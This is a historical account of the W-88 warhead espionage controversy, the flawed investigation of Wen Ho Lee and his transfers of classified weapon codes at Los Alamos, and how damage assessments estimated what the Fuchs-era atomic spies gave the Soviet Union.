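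Garwin argued that China would not copy the W-88 even if it had every detail. The warhead has to fit into a narrow cone, which makes it accurate enough to destroy missile silos but severely constrains the designer. China needed only the ability to retaliate against cities. The committee partly agreed, since it thought China would find an exact replica difficult to build and expected Chinese designers to borrow elements of the W-88 instead. Both sides accepted that China had obtained secret information, but they disagreed, mainly about how much it had and how much this had helped.

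Later in 1999 Panofsky called the committee's claims of nuclear theft largely unsupported. Nicholas Rostow, the committee's former deputy staff director, replied that almost all of its important findings rested on classified information. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but others with access to secret material reached more moderate conclusions. A panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, led by former senator Warren Rudman, reviewed more than 700 documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses. It endorsed the intelligence agencies' own damage assessment and rejected both the view that China had learned very little and the view that China had nearly duplicated the W-88.

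In 2006 the Energy Department declassified the statement that China had obtained some secret information on the W-88, "and perhaps the complete W88 design". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declassification Declassified* (2012), the department then classified the memo authorising this and did not review it for release until 2011. The memo is only two sentences long, so it can hardly have set out the evidence. Nothing still legible in the account of the designers' conclusions goes as far as suggesting that China obtained the complete design.

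## The search for a W-88 suspect: how the investigation fixed on Wen Ho Lee

The weapon designers had established that China knew classified facts about the W-88, but not who had supplied them. In September 1995 the Energy Department began an administrative inquiry, its own preliminary investigation, to find out. According to *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, a chapter of the Justice Department review led by the federal prosecutor Randy Bellows, one department investigator and one FBI agent on loan made four trips in eight months and interviewed only three people apart from the laboratories' counterintelligence officers. The department's final report, which reached the FBI in May 1996, named Wen Ho Lee and his wife, Sylvia, as "the most logical suspects".

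The FBI could have run the investigation itself, but it chose to wait each time the Energy Department told it about the suspected loss, in July, September and October 1995. The department's investigator hoped his inquiry would force the FBI to get involved. "I'll drag them into it," he recalled thinking. Bellows found the FBI's reluctance inexplicable, because finding a spy required the FBI's expertise rather than the department's knowledge of warhead design.

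### What the FBI heard

The investigation's predicate, the factual basis for opening it, should have been the designers' nine points of 8 September 1995, but the department's intelligence office sent those only to the CIA. On 31 October, department officials briefed the FBI in person. No weapon designer was present, and the designers did not know the briefing was happening. The FBI therefore mistook the analysts' much broader view for the panel's.

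Censors have removed the exact wording, but the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) explains the difference in unclassified terms. If stolen secrets explained China's progress, investigators would look for somebody who had handed over W-88 design information in bulk, probably from one place. If China had only the particular facts in the walk-in document, they could have leaked from several places through several people. Far more people know a few of a warhead's measurements than know its whole design, so assuming the broader theft gave investigators a much shorter list of suspects.

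The FBI had several chances to notice the mistake. An October 1995 cable in its files reported that nobody could limit the leak "to any particular laboratory or organization". In September 1996 a weapons scientist told FBI agents that the Navy and contractors would have had W-88 plans. A year later the CIA sent the FBI an assessment that contradicted the Energy Department's account. The assessment included as an attachment the FBI's own summary of the case, which repeated the department's mistaken account.

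The FBI began to recognise the problem only in March 1999, when agents first visited Sandia and happened to speak to a member of the panel. *The Predicate* concludes that the FBI had by then spent almost three years investigating "the wrong crime", a large theft instead of the small one the designers had established.

The Senate Judiciary Committee put more of the blame on the FBI. It argued that proof that China had any classified W-88 information was enough to justify a broad investigation, and that the FBI should have treated the department's inquiry as a starting point. This criticism is fair, because the FBI received the walk-in document before the inquiry ended and could have asked a designer to explain it. But agents who had been told that the experts had already done this had less reason to ask.

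### From many places to Los Alamos

The inquiry dealt with only one of the warheads described in the walk-in document, the W-88. It also covered only the years 1984 to 1988, so it could easily have missed a culprit who passed the information on earlier.

At the October briefing, officials listed four places where the leak might have occurred: Los Alamos, Livermore, the Pantex weapons plant in Texas, and the department's headquarters. The investigators never went to Pantex, and they never examined Sandia, although its engineers had turned the W-88 design into a finished weapon. Headquarters had no usable travel records because the department had no system for tracking foreign travel in the 1980s and no rule required officials to keep the information. The investigators also found no records for Rocky Flats, a weapons plant in Colorado. The lack of records did not rule out anyone at headquarters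 or Rocky Flats, but the final report did not recommend further work at either place.

The investigators said they had stayed away from headquarters to keep the inquiry secret. Bellows's team could not see why two investigators would attract less attention at Los Alamos.

W-88 information had also gone to the Defense Department and its contractors, where the Energy Department had no authority to investigate. According to Thompson and Lieberman, Trulock remembered a plan for the FBI to cover those places at the same time. FBI officials said they knew of no such request, and neither agency investigated there.

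That left Livermore as the main alternative to Los Alamos. A scientist there agreed to look discreetly for documents that might have been the source. He searched only the vault he thought most likely to hold them, and never said that the others held none. He later estimated that Livermore's vaults might hold more than 100,000 documents. In April 1996 the department's investigator also left an interview at Livermore with the date March 1990, which he apparently took to be when the laboratory first had the information. That would have been too late for the theft, but the scientist had been answering a different question. The reviewers wrote that the inquiry excluded a whole laboratory "through this one terrible misunderstanding".

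In February 1996 a Los Alamos scientist tried to widen the search by explaining to the investigators that a warhead takes years to design and test, and that many people have access to the work. His remark is in the notes of the meeting but not in any surviving draft of the report.

### From seventy names to two

To find suspects at Los Alamos, the investigators used a matrix, a comparison of lists to see who appears on more than one. Thompson and Lieberman describe the three lists they wanted:

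- people with access to the W-88 information
- people who had travelled to China between 1984 and 1988
- people who had dealt with Chinese scientists visiting the laboratory.

The investigators could not make the third list because Los Alamos had not kept adequate records of who met the visitors. Seventy employees had travelled to China, and twelve of them also appeared to have had access.

Even the access list was unreliable. The investigators assumed that anyone with a "Q" clearance, which allows access to nuclear secrets, and a job in the right division had seen W-88 information. One person they suspected for a time had never accepted the clearance. They also assumed that the culprit had met Chinese scientists through official work. A similar assumption would have ruled out Fuchs, who gave his secrets to a courier in America.

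Lee was a Taiwan-born American who worked on computer codes in the weapons design division. A handwritten note of 6 June 1995, from before the panel met, listed him along with several others. In 1982 he had telephoned a former Livermore employee whom the FBI suspected of passing secrets to China, and he later denied making the call. He had also admitted sending unclassified but restricted documents to Taiwanese officials. In 1994 a senior Chinese weapons scientist visiting Los Alamos turned out to know him well, although Lee had never reported meeting the man. A source quoted the visitor as saying that Lee had "helped us a lot".

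The FBI opened an inquiry into Lee in 1994 but suspended it in November 1995 to wait for the Energy Department's results. The department suspected Lee partly because the FBI had investigated him. Each agency was relying on the other's suspicions, though neither had connected Lee to the W-88.

Sylvia Lee, who also worked at the laboratory, attracted attention because she had been unusually eager to host Chinese delegations. But she had given the FBI information about these visitors between 1985 and 1991, according to grand jury testimony cited by her husband's lawyers. At least some of her contacts therefore had an innocent explanation that the FBI could have found in its own files.

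Bellows thought that Lee's history fully justified investigating him, but not investigating him alone. The FBI agent on loan had seen the danger of focusing only on Lee. In March 1996 he wrote a plan for the coming full investigation that listed work still to be done at six places, including Livermore, Sandia and Pantex.

The department's intelligence office removed his plan while editing the report. On 5 April its own investigator wrote that it was "premature" to conclude that the Lees were responsible, but by 2 May, after his trip to Livermore, he was calling Lee the "most logical suspect". The final version left out a third suspect, although nobody had found new evidence in that person's favour. It also omitted a statement that investigators still had to check records elsewhere. The FBI agent's name was on the report, but he had not seen the final text.

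The FBI received the report on 28 May 1996 and opened a full investigation of the Lees two days later. It did not investigate anyone else. In December 1997 its headquarters told the Albuquerque office to look into other people named in the report, but the office ignored the instruction until 1999. Will Lueckenhoff, a senior agent who arrived in Albuquerque and began to question the case in late 1998, called the report "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be 300 suspects.

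### Why the leading suspect may still be an unlikely one

Investigators who settle on a suspect early tend to collect evidence about that person and stop looking elsewhere, a habit known as tunnel vision. An invented example shows how badly it can mislead them. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the source is one of twelve people on a list, and an 80 per cent chance that it is somebody else. One of the twelve looks three times as suspicious as each of the others. If we give him three shares of suspicion and the other eleven one share each, there are 14 shares in all. The chance that he is the source is:

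0.2 × 3/14 = 0.043

The chance that the investigators have the right man is about 4 per cent, even though he is the most suspicious person on the list.

More evidence of the same kind would not help much. However suspicious he looks beside the other eleven, his chance cannot rise above 20 per cent, because comparing people on the list does not show whether the culprit is on it. Clearing the other eleven does little either. That leaves his 0.043 against 0.8 for everyone who was never on the list:

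0.043 ÷ (0.043 + 0.8) = 0.05

The result is very different if the investigators have good reason to think that the list includes the culprit:

| Chance that the source is on the list | Chance that it is the leading suspect | The same chance after clearing the other eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 5% |
| 95% | 20% | 80% |

The grounds for the investigation were misreported to the FBI, so agents believed that the secrets could only have come from a small group at Los Alamos. That gave them reason to take Lee very seriously as a suspect. If they had known how many organisations held the same facts, they would have needed evidence that tied him directly to the theft, such as a leaked document that had passed through his hands, and they had no such evidence.

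### The 1997 dispute over a warrant

To watch Lee secretly, the FBI needed an order from a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The FBI had to show probable cause that he was an agent of a foreign power. Its application went first to the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review. The FBI sent it there on 30 June 1997, after Lee had asked to hire a Chinese graduate student.

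The FBI cited Lee's access to W-88 information, his false statements in the 1980s and the Chinese scientist he had failed to report. It had also heard that he helped Chinese scientists with software. In 1986 and 1988 the Lees had visited the Beijing institute that designs China's nuclear weapons, although Los Alamos had approved both trips. Some of the other evidence was thin. For example, the Lees had paid a Hong Kong travel agent in 1992, and the FBI thought the payment might have been for a secret trip to Beijing.

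The department's lawyers turned the request down on 12 August. Allan Kornblum, who supervised their work on it, thought its main flaw was that the FBI had many suspects and had investigated only two. Others on the list had the same access and had also been to China, so nobody could tell whether the Lees stood out. Kornblum had seen matrices work in other cases, including that of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, but investigators in those cases had done more to rule out other suspects. The lawyers also thought much of the evidence was too old to show that Lee was spying in 1997, and that some of it could have an innocent explanation.

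FBI officials later told Senate staff that the department's inquiry had reviewed the other suspects' files and found no comparable incidents, but the lawyers had apparently not been told about that review.

Bellows and the Attorney General's Review Team disagreed with the lawyers, concluding that the last draft of the application established probable cause on the facts as the FBI then presented them and should have gone to the court. The FBI had also left out two facts about the 1994 incident that would have strengthened the application. But the draft repeated the Energy Department's false account of the theft, so the team added that nobody could submit it to a court once the truth was known.

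Senator Arlen Specter (2000), in *Report on the Investigation of Espionage Allegations Against Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, called the FBI's evidence "ample, if not overwhelming". Attorney General Janet Reno disagreed and thought the FBI first had to rule out the rest of the twelve. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that this was the standard for convicting someone at trial, not for issuing a warrant.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. The court would have had to decide whether Lee was working for China, which he could have been doing without leaking anything about the W-88. The report that he had helped Chinese scientists with software was evidence that he was, and its strength did not depend on the list of twelve. Given what the FBI believed at the time, Bellows probably had the better legal argument. But Kornblum was right to distrust the W-88 part of the case, which was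 weaker than he knew because the list itself was flawed. He had wanted the FBI to check the other people on it.

John Lewis, the head of the FBI's national security division, complained to Reno on 20 August. The review went to an official who had never handled such an application, and he sided with the lawyers without speaking to the FBI. Kornblum expected the FBI to come back with more evidence, but his office heard nothing for more than a year. In 2000 Congress passed a law that requires the Attorney General to explain such a refusal in writing if the FBI director asks.

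In August 1998 an undercover agent posing as a Chinese official phoned Lee and asked to meet. Lee agreed, then called back about ten minutes later to refuse, saying that he would have to tell his superiors. He did not report the call promptly, and when security officers asked about it, he did not mention that he had accepted a contact number. The Albuquerque office thought this justified a new application, while its headquarters considered the operation a failure. Lee's behaviour was suspicious, but one might expect a spy to go to the meeting, and an innocent man who had already been investigated once might well have kept quiet about the call.

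### Whether Lee's ethnicity made him a suspect

Robert Vrooman, who ran counterintelligence at Los Alamos until 1998, said publicly that investigators had singled Lee out because he was ethnic Chinese. Lee's lawyers also quoted Vrooman as saying that the investigators had ignored white scientists with the same background and foreign contacts.

Some documents seem to support him. The department's first plan for the inquiry, written in June 1995, proposed to begin by identifying US citizens "of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the design. The author reasoned that Chinese intelligence preferred to recruit such people. The FBI made the same point about Chinese methods in its 1997 request and in its 1999 application to search Lee's home.

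Bellows's team investigated the charge and rejected it. The inquiry had many serious problems, the team wrote in *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, but "racism was not among them." Nobody had carried out the June proposal. The investigators had collected files based on access, travel and contact with visitors, and reviewed all of them. The final report also listed twenty people at Livermore, nine of them born in the United States and eight in China, Taiwan or Hong Kong. Nobody the team interviewed about the two investigators described any sign of bias. The team concluded that Lee's name kept coming up because of his link to the earlier espionage suspect and the FBI's existing inquiry.

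The Senate Judiciary Committee agreed, and questioned Vrooman's motives. He had suggested Lee as a possible suspect, and had later faced discipline for failing to remove Lee's access to secrets. When a senator asked him for documents to support his claim, he said he did not believe there were any. These are good reasons to treat his testimony with caution, though he had also seen the investigation firsthand.

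The committee thought investigators could reasonably say that Chinese intelligence tries to recruit Chinese Americans, but that it would be outrageous to say that Chinese Americans are more likely to spy. That distinction is clear in principle but hard to maintain in a warrant application. If the FBI lists China's recruiting habits among its reasons for suspecting a particular man, it is still using his ancestry as evidence against him. Ancestry was also a poor reason to single out Lee, because several of the other suspects were ethnic Chinese.

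Bellows had strong evidence about how people got onto the lists. He had less evidence about how investigators chose among them, and whether they would have found the same telephone call or trips less suspicious if the scientist had a different background. Lee's lawyers had requested government records that might have helped answer this. The government reached a plea agreement with Lee shortly before it was due to give the judge a large volume of material, so no court decided the question.

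### No charge of passing secrets

The government never charged Lee with giving secrets to China or anyone else. In June 1999 the US attorney in New Mexico told Lee's lawyer that he had ruled out a charge under the most serious espionage law. That December a grand jury indicted Lee for copying and keeping classified computer files, and in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one of the 59 counts. Even before the indictment, the FBI had apparently stopped treating him as a suspect in its renewed search for the source of the W-88 information.

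## Wen Ho Lee's computer transfers and later record checks at Los Alamos

FBI agents searched Wen Ho Lee's office on 5 March 1999 while trying to find out who had given China information about the W-88. They found that Lee had copied a large collection of weapon design software and data to a network connected to the internet. The laboratory's own computers had held records of the copying since 1993.

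### The secure and open networks

Los Alamos had a secure network for classified work and an open network for everything else. Lee had a workstation for each in his office. Neither workstation had a hard drive, so whatever he saved went to a machine elsewhere in the laboratory.

Much of it went to the Common File System, a library of more than 6,000 tape cartridges. Until the laboratory split this library around the end of 1994, it served both the secure and open networks, and only labels separated their files, "red" for secure and "green" for open. Users on the open network could not open red files.

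Scientists sometimes had good reason to move a file from the secure (red) network to the open (green) one. For example, they might run an unclassified calculation on the more powerful secure computers and then want the results back on the open network. A computer called Machine C handled these transfers. It accepted only files marked as unclassified but could not check whether the marking was correct, which was the scientist's responsibility.

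*Statement for the Record* (Reno and Freeh, 2000), testimony to the Senate by the Attorney General and the director of the FBI, describes how Lee got round this. He saved a classified file with the instruction "CL=U", which set its classification level to unclassified. He then put it through Machine C and stored it in one of his green directories. Nobody could do this by accident, but the system had no defence against a scientist with a security clearance who was willing to mislabel a file. Anyone with Lee's identification number and password could then read the file from anywhere in the world.

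### What Lee copied

In 1993 and 1994 Lee gathered classified files into 19 archives, each a single file containing many others, and put them on the open network. He copied 17 of them to nine portable tapes, according to the Attorney General's Review Team's *Final Report* (2000), the full version of the Bellows review. His own computers had no tape drive, so he used a colleague's in another division. The colleague's computer could not reach the secure network, but Lee could still copy the archives from it because he had already moved them to the open network.

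By 1997 the laboratory allowed staff to attach tape drives to secure computers. Lee used a drive to make a tenth tape, "Tape N", directly from the secure network. The FBI had by then been running a full investigation of him for almost a year.

The *Indictment* filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico lists what was on the tapes. Much of it was source code, the human-readable text of the programs that simulate a nuclear explosion. The tapes also held input files, which give a program the exact dimensions and materials of a particular weapon, and tables showing how materials behave at extreme temperatures and pressures.

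| Tape | Main classified contents | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|
| B | Data on materials | Yes |
| C | Complete design codes for primaries and a secondary, with input files | Yes |
| D and F | Codes for simulating a primary's implosion and calculating its yield | No |
| G | Images from simulations of a primary | Yes |
| H | A secondary design code that ran on an ordinary workstation, with input files and data | No |
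| K | Data on materials, in a format that any computer could read | No |
| L and M | A code for simulating the flow of radiation, with test problems | No |
| N | The latest primary design code, with an input file for a specific modern primary and experimental data | No |

The Senate Judiciary Committee put the archives at more than 806 megabytes, and the government compared the whole collection to 400,000 pages. That is about 2,000 characters a page, which is reasonable for typed text. Reno and Freeh said the downloading took Lee nearly 40 hours over 70 days, an average of little more than half an hour a day.

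### How the copying came to light

In December 1998 the Energy Department suspended Lee's access to secrets and moved him out of the weapons design division. The FBI interviewed him at home on 17 January 1999, and three days later he began deleting the files from the open network. By 10 February he had deleted more than 360, including 310 that day after an FBI polygraph examiner told him he had failed a test.

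In January Lee asked the laboratory's computer help desk why some files he had deleted were "not going away". The system kept backup copies for several days in case a user had made a mistake, and the help desk told him how to remove those too.

On 5 March Lee signed a form agreeing to a search of his office. According to Lowe (1999), *Affidavit*, an FBI agent's application to search Lee's home, investigators then found a one-page printout in a notebook, listing the files in a directory Lee had named "KF1". Charles Neil, Lee's supervisor, saw that the directory was on the open network and that the files contained highly classified information. When he tried to open them, he found that most were gone.

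By the end of March, laboratory staff had recovered everything in the directory from archive tapes. The system tagged each action with the user's identification number, so investigators could retrace how Lee had relabelled and moved the files. If the copying itself counts as theft, it was detected between five and six years after it happened.

Investigators learned of the tapes mainly from Lee's own notes. On 10 April, agents found a notebook at his home that indexed 13 tapes, A to M, with the name and size of each file. The entries matched the files on the open network. The notebook also contained a note in Chinese that Tape N's files were not in the KF1 directory. Lee had made Tape N without using the open network, so recovering every deleted file there would not have revealed that the tape existed.

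### The alert of August 1993

The laboratory's monitoring had detected the transfers more than five years earlier. A program called NADIR (Network Anomaly Detection and Intrusion Recording) compared each user's activity with that person's past behaviour. It produced a report if, for example, somebody started working at unusual hours or moved far more files than before. Moving files from the secure side to the open side triggered a report only if the quantity or timing was also unusual.

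In August 1993 NADIR produced a report on Lee because he had moved a large number of files. The one person responsible for following up on such reports did not contact him. Many scientists were moving files because the laboratory was preparing to split its file library, so staff accepted this as the explanation. Nobody told the FBI or the counterintelligence officers.

The Energy Department later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that about 180 users a week had exceeded NADIR's thresholds, which comes to roughly 9,400 reports a year. An investigator working on them full-time, 2,000 hours a year, would have had 13 minutes for each. Because so many transfers were innocent, a report was also very weak evidence against anyone. But a few minutes would have been enough to look at the names of Lee's files, which any weapon designer would have recognised as classified.

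The committee suggested that counterintelligence staff could have compared the flagged users with the people already under investigation. In August 1993 this would not have identified Lee, because the FBI had closed its first case on him in 1984 and did not open another until April 1994. The check would have worked only if someone had reviewed old reports when the new inquiry began. They would then have found the report on Lee within days, while he was still moving files.

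NADIR may have flagged Lee again in 1994, but the records for that year are missing. When the committee asked about them, the Energy Department replied that Lee was not a suspect in 1993 and 1994, but he was one for most of 1994.

### Why nobody searched sooner

The Attorney General's Review Team concluded that the FBI could have searched Lee's files without a warrant as soon as it opened its inquiry on 20 April 1994. The rules for such an inquiry allowed searches where the suspect had no reasonable expectation of privacy, and users in Lee's division at the time had to sign a form stating that security officers audited their files. The FBI also had a specific reason to look, because a source had reported that Lee helped Chinese scientists with computer codes. It closed the inquiry in November 1995 without examining his computer.

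FBI agents in Albuquerque first suggested a search in autumn 1996, but the request soon became confused. A search would have covered the files Lee had already stored, while monitoring would have tracked his activity from then on. Thompson and Lieberman found that the case agent wanted access to Lee's computer but asked the laboratory only for paperwork on reviewing e-mail. Even full access to Lee's e-mail would not have exposed the transfers, because he had not made them by e-mail.

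Terry Craig, a counterintelligence officer at the laboratory, told the agent that Lee's division had not yet joined a new training programme in which users agreed to monitoring. This was true, but Lee had signed a different consent form on 19 April 1995, and it was in a binder in his division. Craig also said that the division's computers did not display warning banners, but a banner appeared each time a user logged on. He had relied on his experience elsewhere in the laboratory and had not asked anyone in the division.

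Craig gave the agent three documents on computer policy. One stated that the laboratory or the government could inspect any user's computer without notice. The agent had promised to send the documents to the FBI's national security lawyers, but he "got distracted" and never did. He later described himself as computer illiterate.

People dropped the exceptions from the lawyers' advice as they passed it on. Marion Bowman, a senior lawyer in the unit, remembered saying that the FBI would need a warrant unless there was a banner or Lee had signed a waiver. The lawyer handling the request mentioned only the banner exception to a supervisor at FBI headquarters. The supervisor then wrote to Albuquerque that a court order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act was "the needed authority", and mentioned no exceptions, so an agent who read the message had no reason to look for a signed waiver.

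In spring 1997 the FBI began drafting the surveillance request that the Justice Department later rejected. Lee's office computer was on an early list of targets, but somebody crossed it out for reasons that remain unclear. On 6 May, less than a month after Lee had made Tape N, an agent asked whether Lee knew enough to copy information from a mainframe to a disk.

An agent with experience of computer crime joined the case in 1998 and doubted that a warrant was necessary. She did not see Craig's documents, which were in the Albuquerque files. She hinted that the Energy Department could search its own computer, but department officials believed they were not allowed to investigate once the FBI had taken over. In February 1999, laboratory staff were still telling the FBI that there was no banner.

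Thompson and Lieberman were less sure than Bellows's team that the 1995 form would have permitted the search the FBI wanted. The team considered the legality of a search somewhat less clear in 1994 than in 1996, because only after the first inquiry had begun did Lee sign the consent form and some of the banners appear. But the FBI could have made progress without settling the law on private files, by asking the laboratory for its transfer logs, which recorded the names of files and what users did with them, but not their contents. The logs went back to 1993, and a programmer could have extracted Lee's entries in between a week and two months.

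A search in November 1996 would have found most of what the FBI discovered in 1999, according to the Attorney General's Review Team. The search would probably also have kept Lee from making Tape N.

### How sensitive the codes were

At Lee's bail hearing in December 1999, Stephen Younger, who ran the laboratory's nuclear weapons work, testified that in the wrong hands the files could "change the global strategic balance". Richard Krajcik, the deputy head of Lee's division, called the source codes the "crown jewels" of the weapons programme. He said the only such collections were those at Los Alamos and Livermore and the one Lee had made for himself.

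Lee maintained in his memoir that the tapes were work-related and routine, according to the Southeast Missourian. Experts for the defence argued that much of the material was already public. Reno and Freeh replied that these experts had not examined the tapes, but acknowledged that the judge gave weight to their testimony. The two sides also disagreed about whether the material was classified. The Congressional Research Service noted that it was not classified at the time. Los Alamos had handled many of the files as "Protect as Restricted Data", a holding category for computer data that nobody had yet reviewed. Reno and Freeh insisted that the files were secret or confidential.

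Experts also disagreed about whether the codes could replace testing. Neil told the FBI that a designer who had them would not need to run any tests, but Garwin doubted this.

Garwin's view is more convincing for a new design, because a foreign designer could not know whether adjustments based on American tests would suit a different weapon. The codes would be much more reliable for an American weapon whose dimensions were in the input files. The collection was therefore probably most useful to a state that wanted to copy an American design and could manufacture the parts. It was much more valuable as a complete set than in pieces, and a single code from it might well have been as unremarkable as Lee suggested.

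The government's actions did not always match its warnings. The Senate Judiciary Committee considered the files extremely sensitive, but noted that the government waited nine months after discovering the transfers to arrest Lee and did not try to monitor his communications during that time. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, unlawfully keeping Tape L, and the government dropped the other charges.

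### What the logs could not show

The logs were excellent evidence that someone using Lee's account had copied classified files, but they could not show where a tape went after he removed it from the drive.

Investigators never recovered seven of the ten classified tapes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Lee told investigators that the missing tapes were still in his office on 23 December 1998. Reno and Freeh described the tapes as missing and allegedly destroyed, and acknowledged that the FBI had found no direct evidence that Lee passed classified information to a foreign government.

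The FBI did not know how many tapes there were. Just before the plea hearing, Lee revealed that he had copied some of them, so 14 or more tapes could have been missing instead of seven. By then the government had interviewed over 1,000 witnesses and examined more than a million computer files. Reno and Freeh thought the government would probably never have learned of the copies without the plea negotiations.

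Classified files could also have leaked from the archives on the open network. In March 1998, shortly before a trip to Taiwan, Lee asked the help desk how to reach his files from overseas. In Taiwan, he opened one of the 19 archives and transferred two unclassified files from it. The Attorney General's Review Team reported that the FBI could not tell from the available logs whether Lee, or someone else with his password, had transferred classified files the same way.

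The logs also started only in 1993, the year of Lee's first known transfer, so they could not show whether he had copied anything earlier. That made them useless to the W-88 investigators, who were looking for a leak between 1984 and 1988.

The logs also could not show why Lee made the copies. The entries would look about the same whether he was collecting files for China, preparing to look for a job elsewhere or building a private library for his own work. Prosecutors pointed to the deletions as a sign of guilt. The deletions are good evidence that he knew he had broken the rules, but he would have had almost as much reason to delete the files if he had kept the tapes for himself as if he had been a spy.

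### Lost drives, phantom disks and a police raid

In 2000, after Lee's arrest, two hard drives disappeared at Los Alamos and later turned up behind a copying machine. According to *Science and Security*, they belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, whose job is to find and disable nuclear devices, such as a terrorist's bomb. Reno and Freeh later listed the incident among their reasons for settling with Lee, because a jury might have taken it as a sign that security at Los Alamos was lax.

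In July 2004 the laboratory reported that two classified disks were missing, and its director suspended most work there. Investigators concluded about six months later that the disks had never existed, although staff had prepared bar codes for them and entered them in the inventory. When an item on an inventory can't be found, the inventory may simply be wrong, so it is worth confirming that the item existed before looking for a thief.

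In October 2006, local police on a drug investigation searched a woman's home and found classified papers and a portable memory device with more classified files. She had worked for a laboratory contractor, scanning old classified documents into a computer archive. She had taken copies, so an inventory of the archive would have shown nothing missing.

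## How investigators worked out what the other side had learned

A government that knows its secrets have leaked still needs a damage assessment, which is a formal judgement of what it lost and how much this helped the other side.

Assessors usually begin by listing everything the spy could have accessed. They then try to establish what the spy actually passed on, using a confession, a captured document or something the rival accidentally reveals. In February 1947, for instance, the American delegate Bernard Baruch reportedly told a congressional committee that Soviet diplomats at the United Nations were using phrases and asking questions that could only have come from classified information. The story appears in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's account of the atomic spies then known.

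The last step is to estimate what difference the information made. This is the hardest step because the answer depends on how fast the rival would have progressed without it.

### Years saved

Assessors often express the damage as a number of years:

years saved = years the rival would have needed alone − years it actually took

Suppose a rival steals a bomb design and tests a bomb four years later. The four years are a matter of record, but the other number is a guess, and the answer depends entirely on it:

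| Guess at the time needed alone | Years saved |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 |
| 7 years | 3 |
| 10 years | 6 |

Even a modest uncertainty about how long a rival would have needed without the stolen information makes the estimate of time saved very uncertain. If the rival took four years and an analyst thinks it would otherwise have needed five, give or take two, the analyst's estimate is that the theft saved one year, give or take two. The theft may have saved three years, or it may have delayed the rival by a year by sending its designers in the wrong direction.

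A stolen design also saves time only if designing the bomb would have taken longer than the rest of the project. Suppose the theft cuts the design work from five years to three, but the rival's reactor needs four years to make enough plutonium. Because the two jobs run side by side, the bomb is ready in four years instead of five, and the theft saves only one year. If the reactor needs six years, the theft saves no time.

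### What Fuchs could reach and what he admitted

Klaus Fuchs, whom investigators had identified from decrypted telegrams, was an unusually good subject for an assessment because he confessed.

It was fairly easy to find out what Fuchs had access to. In New York he was one of three British scientists with complete access to the work on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating uranium. At Los Alamos nobody withheld anything about the bomb from him. Hans Bethe, his former superior there, told a newspaper in 1950 that Fuchs had not worked on the hydrogen bomb but knew the principles and could read any of the documents.

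Bethe was wrong about the work. In spring 1946 Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann devised a new way to ignite a hydrogen bomb, and on 28 May they applied for a patent on it. In *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (1997), the Russian weapon scientist Goncharov describes the invention as the forerunner of the design that eventually worked.

Fuchs gave the technical details of his spying to Michael Perrin, a British atomic energy official, on 30 January 1950, three days before his arrest. A later book on Fuchs includes the record as *Appendix B. Klaus Fuchs's Confession to Michael Perrin, January 30, 1950*. In his general confession, excerpted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said he had at first meant only to tell Moscow that work on a bomb was under way. He ended up supplying the design of the plutonium bomb, which he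 considered the worst thing he had done. In May and June he signed two statements for the FBI, one with the technical details and one without.

A confession is only as reliable as the spy's memory and honesty. Britain sent the full text of Fuchs's confession to Washington, where the Joint Committee heard it in a closed session and discussed making it public. The argument against publication was that Moscow might learn details that its couriers had garbled. Fuchs might even have included secrets he had never passed on, hoping that newspapers would print them.

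Klaus Fuchs's confession left out at least one disclosure. He told the FBI in 1950 that he had not passed on the new method of igniting a hydrogen bomb, but Soviet papers published since 1991 show that he handed over a detailed description of it, with a sketch, in London in March 1948.

The committee had less evidence about the other three people it counted as betrayers of atomic secrets. Alan Nunn May said that most of what he gave away was about to be published anyway. The committee did not believe him and thought it "prudent to assume" that he had told Moscow nearly everything important. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had worked on reactors in Canada, disappeared into the Soviet Union in September 1950. Nobody had shown that he spied before then, but the committee treated everything he knew as lost to the Soviets.

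Assuming the worst is sensible for a government preparing for a possible war, but it is a poor way to work out what happened. If Pontecorvo told Moscow nothing until he arrived there, he could not have sped up the bomb the Soviet Union had tested a year earlier.

For David Greenglass, the behaviour of the Soviet officers who dealt with him gave the committee a better clue to what they had learned. One of them asked him for a mathematical formula for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that drive the implosion, and he could not supply it. Harry Gold's superior later ordered Gold back to New Mexico to get more from Fuchs, but did not think Greenglass was worth another visit. The committee ranked Greenglass the least damaging of the four.

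### The atomic bomb

Early estimates of how much time Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union ranged widely. Robert Oppenheimer thought it might be as much as a year, and General Groves suggested about a year. William Laurence, the science writer of the *New York Times*, estimated at least three years and possibly ten. The Joint Committee settled on a minimum of 18 months for all four spies together.

The committee arrived at this figure by reasoning that the American project would have been at least 18 months further on if the United States had known early in the war what Moscow had learned by the end of 1945. That is a reasonable way to value the secrets, but it measures the time they would have saved the Americans, and Soviet scientists worked under different conditions. Germany had invaded and partly destroyed their country, so each problem might have taken them longer to solve without the secrets.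 But after Hiroshima they also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started.

Evidence from the Soviet side now allows a rough check. In October 1945 Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, received a detailed plan of the plutonium bomb, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Soviet scientists tested their copy in August 1949 and a better bomb of their own in 1951. Without a design to copy, their first test would have come about two years later, assuming their own bomb would still have been ready in 1951.

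The true figure could be smaller, because the Soviet scientists might have finished their own bomb sooner if they had not been copying an American one. It could also be larger, because the stolen data and the 1949 test must have helped them with the 1951 design. *The spy who changed everything* (Salon, 2017), an extract by a biographer of Fuchs, also considers a figure of two years. The biographer had by then met the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, though Flerov had not wanted to talk about espionage.

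Historians now often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Oppenheimer, Groves and the committee were therefore all fairly close, though the committee reached its figure indirectly. Laurence's estimate of ten years is very hard to reconcile with the fact that the Soviet Union had a better bomb of its own by 1951.

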